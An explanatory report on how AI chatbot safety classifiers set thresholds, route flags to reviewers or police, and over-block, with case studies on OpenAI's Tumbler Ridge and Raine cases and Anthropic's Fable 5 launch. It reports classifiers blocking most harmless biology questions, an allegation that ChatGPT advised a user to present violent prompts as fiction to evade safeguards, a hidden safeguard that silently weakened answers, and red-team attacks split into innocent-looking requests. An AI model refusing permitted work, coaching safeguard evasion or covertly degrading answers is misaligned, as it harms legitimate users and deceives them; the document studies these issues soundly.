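Classifiers that reason before their verdict tend to do badly when few false positives are allowed. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to classify text with and without written reasoning. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and 13.8% with it, averaged over several tests. Reasoning improved accuracy at the default threshold, but it pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

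*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same problem in a guard model for images and text. The reasoning version put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold could change almost no decisions. The version that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5. A company that wants reasoning for an unfamiliar policy may have to accept whatever false-positive rate the reasoning version produces. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes recovered much of what each did well.

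Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute for using its token probabilities. With false positives limited to 1%, stated confidence caught no harmful items on several tests. Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

A threshold that keeps false positives within the limit on a sample may still flag too many harmless messages in use, because a sample gives only an estimate of the true rate. Conformal calibration allows for this. Suppose a team wants to flag at most 1% of harmless messages and scores a sample of 999. It then flags a new message only if at most nine of the 999 scored as high or higher. A new harmless message from the same kind of traffic is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of ranking in the top ten and being flagged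 is at most 1%.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal calibration to email classifiers. With Claude Sonnet 4, the false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The models accessed through an API gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so the threshold could move only in large steps.

This kind of guarantee holds on average over all the samples a team might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that is too low. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter version that keeps the error rate within the limit for, say, 95% of possible samples. The stricter version gives a more cautious threshold and usually needs more labelled data. Neither version protects a company whose traffic changes after it takes the sample.

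### Sending uncertain cases to people

A product can also send the least certain cases to human reviewers, which adds a second threshold. Suppose λ = 10, a review is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, and reviewers are always right. Review is better than allowing a message when 10*p* > 0.2, and better than blocking it when 1 − *p* > 0.2. The product should therefore allow messages with *p* below 2%, block those above 80%, and send the rest to reviewers. Without reviewers, it would block everything above 9%.

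How much review helps depends on whether the classifier's mistakes are among its uncertain verdicts. Hu ranked each general model's verdicts by confidence, set aside the least certain ones for review and measured the error rate on the rest:

| Model | Errors with no review | Errors left after setting aside 20% | Errors left after setting aside 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
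| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Human review worked best for the model that made the fewest errors without it. Temperature scaling wouldn't make review work better for the other models, because it doesn't change which messages rank as more or less certain. Few companies could pay people to read half of their traffic, but the share of uncertain messages should be much smaller in real traffic than in a test full of difficult items.

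Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, simple model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong. It uses the probabilities of the language model's possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and two answers that the language model can give instead of yes or no, one for insufficient evidence and one for an unclear policy. The researchers suggest sending cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and using cases where the policy is unclear to improve it.

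The researchers assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an undetected error. On OpenAI's test set, with GPT-4o mini as the classifier, trusting every verdict cost $127. The best standard method for choosing uncertain cases sent 331 to reviewers and cost $132, more than no review. The second model sent 148 cases and reduced the cost to $38.

The gains were less consistent on a set of 1,500 short videos. With GPT-4o mini, the new method cost $22, compared with $37 for the best standard method, but for two of the nine models it still cost more than trusting every verdict. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on the business lost when customers leave. If they had counted harm to the public, errors would have been more expensive and review would have been worth its cost more often.

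### Testing a threshold before enforcing it

Because public tests differ so much from real traffic, a company should test a threshold on its own product before blocking anyone. Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment was one such test. Cloud services offer settings that can be used for this. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode", which reports what a guardrail finds but takes no action. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, its service can return the category and severity of harmful content even at levels the deployer has chosen not to block. Microsoft also has an "Annotate only" setting for some other checks, such as the one for jailbreaks.

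These logs show how many messages each threshold would have flagged, but people have to label a sample to find out how many of those flags would have been right. In the example of a million messages, labelling 1,000 of the 23,900 flagged messages would give an estimate of precision with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Misses are much harder to measure. Only about one in a thousand unflagged messages is harmful, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three harmful ones. Companies can measure misses more efficiently by dividing the unflagged messages into bands by score and labeling more from the band just below the threshold. If that band has 40,000 messages and 15 of the 1,000 that people label are harmful, it contains about 600 misses.

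Harmful messages in the lowest band are still hard to count by sampling. If the band holds 936,100 messages and a sample of 1,000 contains no harmful ones, the harmful share of the band could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 2,800 messages. The company can narrow this estimate by looking for misses in other ways, such as through user reports or a second classifier of a different design.

*Iris Content Guard* advises teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. The sample should cover the languages and groups that use the product, because the same threshold can work better for some than for others. The classifier scores 14 categories separately, so teams can set a different threshold for each.

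A silent test can't show how users will behave once blocking starts. Some will reword harmless requests until they get through, and attackers will use blocks to work out where the threshold is. A company can limit the damage from a bad setting by first enforcing the new threshold on a small share of traffic. It also has to repeat the silent test when the vendor updates the classifier.

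## What happens after a message is flagged?

Once a message scores above the threshold, the company has to decide how to handle the message and the person who sent it. The mildest response is to log the message without telling the user, and the most severe is to call the police.

### From a log entry to a call to the police

| Response | Certainty it needs | What a mistake costs the user |
|---|---|---|
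| Log the flag | Very little | Some privacy, and more if someone later reads the chat |
| Warn the user | Little, unless warnings count towards a ban | Annoyance, or reluctance to ask again |
| Show a helpline | Little | Annoyance |
| Block the reply | Moderate, but less for the gravest harms | An answer, unless rewording the question works |
| Limit the account | High | A feature, or full answers to later questions |
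| Ban the account | Very high | Chat history, a paid subscription and any work that depends on them |
| Tell a parent or another contact | Signs of acute danger, checked by a person | Private thoughts revealed to family, which is unsafe in some homes |
| Tell the police | Disputed | An investigation or an arrest |

The cost rule for blocking can be adapted to the other responses. Let *f* be the harm done by acting against a harmless person, and *b* the good done by acting against a dangerous one. Acting makes sense when the probability of danger is above *f* / (*f* + *b*). Here are three cases with invented values:

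- **Helpline:** *f* = 1 and *b* = 20, so the product should show it above about 5%.
- **Ban:** *f* = 100 and *b* = 50, so the company should ban above 67%.
- **Police:** *f* = 1,000 and *b* = 100,000, so the company should call them above 1%.

A more severe response doesn't always require more certainty, because a call to the police that prevents a killing does so much good. But the benefit is that large only if the police can find the person and act in time. This reasoning also doesn't account for people who stop confiding in a chatbot because it might report them.

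Even a very accurate process would report mostly harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 50 of them are planning an attack. If the process reports 40 of those 50 and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the other users, the police would receive 1,040 names, with 25 harmless people for each person planning an attack. Investigating them all would still be worthwhile under the 1% rule, but a police force might disagree.

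After a message is flagged, a company can change how its main model responds to the user without removing the account. OpenAI plans to have ChatGPT answer more cautiously when someone's recent chats show warning signs of violence, and to end chats in which the user fixates on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), a blog summary of an OpenAI post. A company can also pass the flagged request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.

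In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. Repeated misuse can lead to a ban, so a harmless user whose messages are wrongly flagged several times could lose their account.

### How OpenAI reviews what it flags

OpenAI's fullest public description of its process is *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists to look for possible violations. Trained staff then assess flagged accounts and conversations, looking at the surrounding chat and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, where investigators use structured criteria to judge the risk. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

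Most flags can't go to a human reviewer, because a person can't review a message in the moment before ChatGPT replies. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the usual response is to warn the user or block the reply, and bans for egregious behaviour are rare. The 2024 EU report says the violations behind a ban are "typically" determined by manual review, so some bans may happen without it.

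If OpenAI's systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, the company may alert parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. Those parents can't read the chats. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive such alerts.

Public figures give little indication of how well any of this works. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearing house NCMEC in the first half of 2026, but gives no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes enforcement and complaint data for the EU in separate spreadsheets. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these spreadsheets can count several actions against one piece of content and that they count warnings as suspensions, so the suspension totals overstate the number of locked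 accounts.

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals, which appear here for the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the success rate of appeals tripled. Appeals could have succeeded more often because more bans were wrong or because reviewers became more lenient. Anthropic overturned about 0.4% of its bans in 2026, but that also doesn't show how many were wrong, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. Some of the bans were for using Claude from unsupported countries rather than for content. Appeals have succeeded much more often on social platforms in the EU, which reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users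 appealed, according to the European Commission.

Users can also report harmful replies that the automated systems miss. In 2025, researchers set up an account for a 13-year-old in Ireland and used it to report 20 harmful ChatGPT replies. OpenAI answered one report within two weeks, without indicating which, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and used a single account, and OpenAI may have acted on reports it didn't answer.

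### Tumbler Ridge: a ban but no call to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She also killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school and wounded more than two dozen people, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). She then killed herself.

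OpenAI banned the suspect in a Canadian mass shooting eight months before the attack. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company's systems flagged her account in June 2025 for possible use in furthering violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police, according to CGTN (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI decided not to because its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". A spokesperson said the company tries to balance privacy with public safety and to avoid the unintended effects of reporting people too readily.

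The banned user opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter’s Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026). A company that bans a user without telling anyone else can lose track of them if it doesn't recognise their new account.

The courts are now considering who decided against calling the police, and why. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes an amended complaint filed on 8 December by Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school. Stacey alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. He also alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar, who was using the second account, to present violent prompts as fiction to get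 round its safeguards.

OpenAI denies that its reputation or valuation influenced the decision, and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved. In a motion filed on 6 December, the company said the model had declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged the user to seek professional help in over 500 messages. These figures support OpenAI's argument that the main model often behaved properly, but account monitoring is also meant to detect patterns like 1,800 refusals for one person. The reported figures don't show how many came after the ban.

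Other plaintiffs make similar claims. Teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI on 2 September, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia sued later that month, claiming that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. No court has ruled on OpenAI's liability. In Stacey's case, a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is set for 11 February 2027.

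### What OpenAI changed after the shooting

OpenAI set out its changes on 26 February in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. It promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures in response to Canada school* (2026). It would also direct users to local helplines, The Logic reported. Most importantly, OpenAI made its referral criteria more flexible. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, said OpenAI would have reported the 2025 account under the new criteria.

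In the letter, OpenAI says it had been changing its referral rules "over the past several months", so some of the changes probably came before the shooting. New rules don't help with old cases unless someone reopens them. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it.

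OpenAI's April description of the threshold still requires a risk to be imminent and credible, but a user no longer has to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This lets reviewers act on a worrying pattern but makes their decisions harder to predict or check.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is roughly one referral per million users or fewer, since the service has hundreds of millions of users. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the referral threshold is now right without knowing how many of the people referred were dangerous. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

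In a case from March 2026, a 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reviewed the chats and told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. After his arrest, he lost his job as a financial analyst at an investment bank. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had named a victim, a place and a deadline, so the case would have been fairly easy to refer even under a strict threshold.

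Hard cases lack those details. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, argues for a law that would make companies report clear threats. It concedes that such a law might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge, and proposes that an independent body of experts decide borderline cases. That would take the decision away from a company with a reputation to protect, but the experts would still have to read the private chats. Other companies disclose less than OpenAI. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, counts two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.

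### Raine v. OpenAI: hundreds of flags on one account

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, citing the company's moderation records to argue that its systems detected the danger and did nothing effective about it.

According to the complaint, as Tech Policy Press reports it, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* says OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

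If the scores were calibrated, at least about 100 of the 181 higher-scoring messages probably contained self-harm content (158 × 0.5 + 23 × 0.9). A single message above 90% could be a song lyric or a homework question, but dozens of high scores from one teenager over several months are much harder to explain that way. A company that responds only to single messages therefore ignores its best evidence. Even so, the scores estimate only whether a message is about self-harm, and many people who write about it are in no immediate danger. A company would need to know how many other accounts had similar records to choose a threshold for intervening.

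Courthouse News reports that, according to the complaint, the moderation system also gave a 0% self-harm risk score to a photograph, sent by Adam on the day he died, that showed the means he would use. The object might look harmless to a classifier that receives only the picture, without the context of months of conversation.

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. His parents say the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, according to Fortune (2025).

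Both sides could be right about the helpline messages. Showing a helpline disrupts a conversation so little that a product can do it on weak evidence, and OpenAI may have done it often. The parents argue that the evidence had become strong enough to justify a stronger response. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they want OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, and to introduce parental controls and mandatory age checks. An automatic cut-off would prevent further harmful answers, but it could also leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, and it would interrupt nurses and novelists who discuss these methods for their work.

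In October 2025, the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. Their lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) says the amendment changes the claim from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. If the parents can prove this, the main failure was the company's choice of rules, which a more accurate classifier would not have fixed. The case had not gone to trial when OpenAI filed its answer a month later.

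### Accounts banned by mistake

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. According to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, the company marked the fault as resolved within three hours but was still finding affected users that evening. By the next morning it had restored the accounts and emailed their owners. The log doesn't include the number of accounts or the cause, which may not have involved a classifier.

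Posts on OpenAI's forum describe what such a ban is like for the user. They are individual reports, mostly from one side, so they can't show how often mistakes happen.

A student who lost access on 5 June wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that they had appealed for days without a reply and could no longer open the debugging threads, discussions of papers and experiment notes in their account. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl wrote that they had paid for the service for more than three years and received only automated responses to their appeals. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella reported a rejection without explanation. OpenAI's staff replied that a known fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked rvarella to open a support ticket.

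In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the recruiter tanwe describes using ChatGPT to sort job applications from security specialists, whose CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development". OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal. Tanwe blames a classifier error. If that is right, the system misclassified a description of someone's past work as a request for help with an attack. The stated category helped tanwe guess what had gone wrong, but a user who is given no reason can't tell a reviewer what the classifier got wrong.

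Tanwe suspected that no person had read the appeal, because other users had quoted the same rejection message. A standard reply doesn't prove automated review, since human reviewers use templates too. OpenAI's 2024 EU report states that a human agent reviews appeals against terminated accounts.

*Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026) shows how hard it is to establish what happened. Madbaron believed that the June fault had caused the ban and that an automatic system had rejected the appeal. An employee replied that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. The employee also confirmed that support staff can't reverse a final decision or start a second review.

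That rule is risky when a fault affects many accounts at once. Users who appeal immediately may get a final decision before the company knows about the fault, while those who wait get their accounts back automatically. A company can avoid this by reopening every appeal it decided during the affected period. It can also let people download their chats while they appeal, which reduces the harm of a wrongful ban without weakening enforcement against anyone else.

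### The people who read the chats

To review flags better, companies need more reviewers or fewer flags. In the earlier example of a million messages, the classifier flagged 23,900. One reviewer spending two minutes on each would need about 800 hours, or 100 working days. Two minutes may be enough to assess a single message, but not months of conversation. Grouping flags by account would save time and give reviewers more context. For example, Adam Raine's 377 flagged messages would have been one case to assess.

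Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of OpenAI reviewers who have to search millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing material and can't keep up. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living". As classifiers get better at picking out the worst chats, reviewers spend more of their day reading about violence and despair. A backlog also makes human review less useful, because a reviewer who reaches a suicidal message a week late can't help in time.

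Human review mostly intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. In the same example, 19,900 of the 23,900 flagged messages were harmless. Many would be things people tell a chatbot because they don't want to tell a person, such as a violent fantasy or a question about an overdose. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk of leaks, but a stranger still reads the chat. Solomon's request to reassess a year of flagged messages would have exposed many more chats to reviewers, in the hope of finding another dangerous user.

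Chats can also reach people outside the company. Government agencies sent OpenAI 146 requests for user content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the company had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December, a federal judge ruled that most of those chats could become public, with specific guidance on weapons and explosives redacted.

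## What happened when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 behind broad classifiers?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set the model's classifiers to block far more than it considered dangerous. They diverted most biology and chemistry questions, including plainly harmless ones, to a weaker model. Anthropic said it would narrow the classifiers after launch, and in August it did so for biology. At the end of November, it stopped general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards improved.

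### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

In April, Anthropic had judged an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, too risky to release to the public. It gave the model only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

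In June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, went to Glasswing partners. Everyone else got Fable 5, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

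Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking more. It was concerned that well-resourced groups might use its models for dangerous research, and the models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models that Anthropic had not trained for the task did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Someone could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus.

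Harmless and dangerous research can also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Similarly, the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic sorts biology requests into clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for good or harm), very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It wants the classifier to block everything harmful or dual-use. The classifier also blocks some very likely harmless requests as a safety margin. At launch, this margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology requests.

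Weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms supports a wide margin when a miss could be catastrophic. Fallback strengthens the argument by making false alarms less harmful, since the user still gets an answer. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

The plan depended on the classifiers resisting attack. Anthropic reports that testers in an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that an easily jailbroken Fable could pose a national-security risk that would prompt government intervention in other technologies. The US government restricted the model in June, and Anthropic suspended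 access to both versions and later restored it.

### Under 5% of sessions

According to Anthropic, the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The share of messages flagged could be much lower, because a session counts once however many messages it contains. For example, if there were 1,000 sessions of 20 messages each and the classifiers flagged one message in each of 50 sessions, they would have triggered in 5% of sessions but flagged only 0.25% of messages.

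The weaker model, Opus, would answer a higher share of messages, because a conversation in Claude's apps stays on it after a fallback unless the user switches back. If each flag came halfway through a conversation, Opus would answer about 2.5% of all messages.

These shares are not comparable with the 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's researchers reported for Constitutional Classifiers++, which had a much narrower policy.

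An average over all users also hides large differences between them. A programmer who builds websites might never trigger a fallback, while a biology teacher might trigger one in nearly every session. Outside testers, whose questions included a lot of science, found much higher rates:

| What the testers counted | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% |
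| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% |
| Harmless exam questions in one small test | 36% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

The small test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for AI models. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43:

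| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The classifiers blocked harmless questions, including one about what happens to a giraffe population when the environment favours the tallest animals and one about how long the body takes to restore an energy store in the muscles after hard exercise.

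The overall 36% depends on the choice of subjects, and a test with more philosophy would have produced a lower figure. The rates for each subject are rough because each had only 15 questions. The true rate for high-school biology could plausibly be as low as 78%. The gap between biology and virology could be due to chance, but the gap between biology and mathematics is far too large for that.

The computer-security result seems to contradict Vals AI's, but the tests may have used different kinds of questions. MMLU questions test textbook knowledge, whereas Anthropic designed its cybersecurity classifier to stop people from carrying out attacks.

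In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. He still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model available.

### What a benchmark score meant

Fallback made it hard to tell which model a benchmark was measuring. A tester could count Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score, or count every block as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports how much the choice mattered in Vals AI's results:

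| Test | Opus 4.8's answers counted | Blocks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond under the first method and 94th under the second. The 37.62-point gap between the two scores comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a block, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.62% of the test.

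The higher score mostly reflects what a user gets with fallback switched on, and the lower score mostly reflects what a developer gets without it. Neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science. The overall index hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at the index would have missed the problem.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Testers had to search separate log entries to find out when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had switched models.

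The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had begun keeping prompts and replies for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

This retention rule applied to all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee viewed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A company with confidential data still had to accept the rule or do without the model, even if its requests never triggered a classifier.

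### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against people suspected of building rival frontier models. A commenter in *System Card*, a Hacker News thread about the launch, quoted Anthropic as originally saying that the safeguard would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests and "not be visible to the user".

Anthropic apologised and withdrew the hidden version within days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the replacement in a changelog entry for 11 June, two days after launch. The new version uses a classifier that switches to an Opus model for work such as building the systems that train very large models or designing specialised chips.

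Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. It also had a commercial interest, because its terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models. In one heading of the system card, Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards".

Hiding a safeguard helps security because attackers can't use blocks to learn how to get around it. But a hidden safeguard is much worse for people the company suspects by mistake. An engineer given a deliberately weakened answer might spend days looking for errors in their own work. They would have no reason to appeal, so Anthropic would receive fewer reports of false positives. Testers, who could identify fallbacks, couldn't tell which answers had been weakened.

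A fallback can still go unnoticed in products that other companies build on Claude. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that if a streamed reply is blocked before the first word, the stream contains no marker. The developer has to check the usage record to see which model answered and decide whether to tell the user. Developers also have to turn on fallback for each request, or a block returns a refusal.

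### The repair in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

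In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company expected the biggest improvement in everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results, and in biology lessons. It also expected doctors and nurses to get more help with clinical work.

The 85% figure measures the fall in the number of fallbacks, not in the false-positive rate. It doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks involve harmless requests, or whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one. Because the update didn't affect cybersecurity, the figure also doesn't measure the change in total fallbacks.

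Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic considers biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good, but it acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Fable 5.1 and the meaning of a false positive

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone on 1 September and kept the less restricted Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at hacking.

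One change helps defenders in particular. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for their own software and attackers often don't. The rule will still block some legitimate researchers who study other companies' software.

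Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless but sensitive requests through the API and 0.34% on Anthropic's own website. These figures measure the main model's refusals, not the classifiers' false-positive rate, because Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and other extra safeguards that it uses in production.

The system card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". A toxicologist's harmless question within the blocked area therefore doesn't count as a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block it. So a company can have a low false-positive rate under its own policy and still turn away many harmless users.

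Trajectory Labs, an outside tester hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. But in ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions led to a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Classifiers broad enough to block all of those requests would also have blocked a lot of ordinary security work.

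### What Fable 5.2 blocks and who pays

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the same arrangement as before, with one underlying model and looser safeguards for Mythos users, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what the Fable models still block:

| Request | What happens | Does Anthropic charge for a request blocked before any output? |
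|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Much dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers | Yes, if the distillation classifier blocks it |

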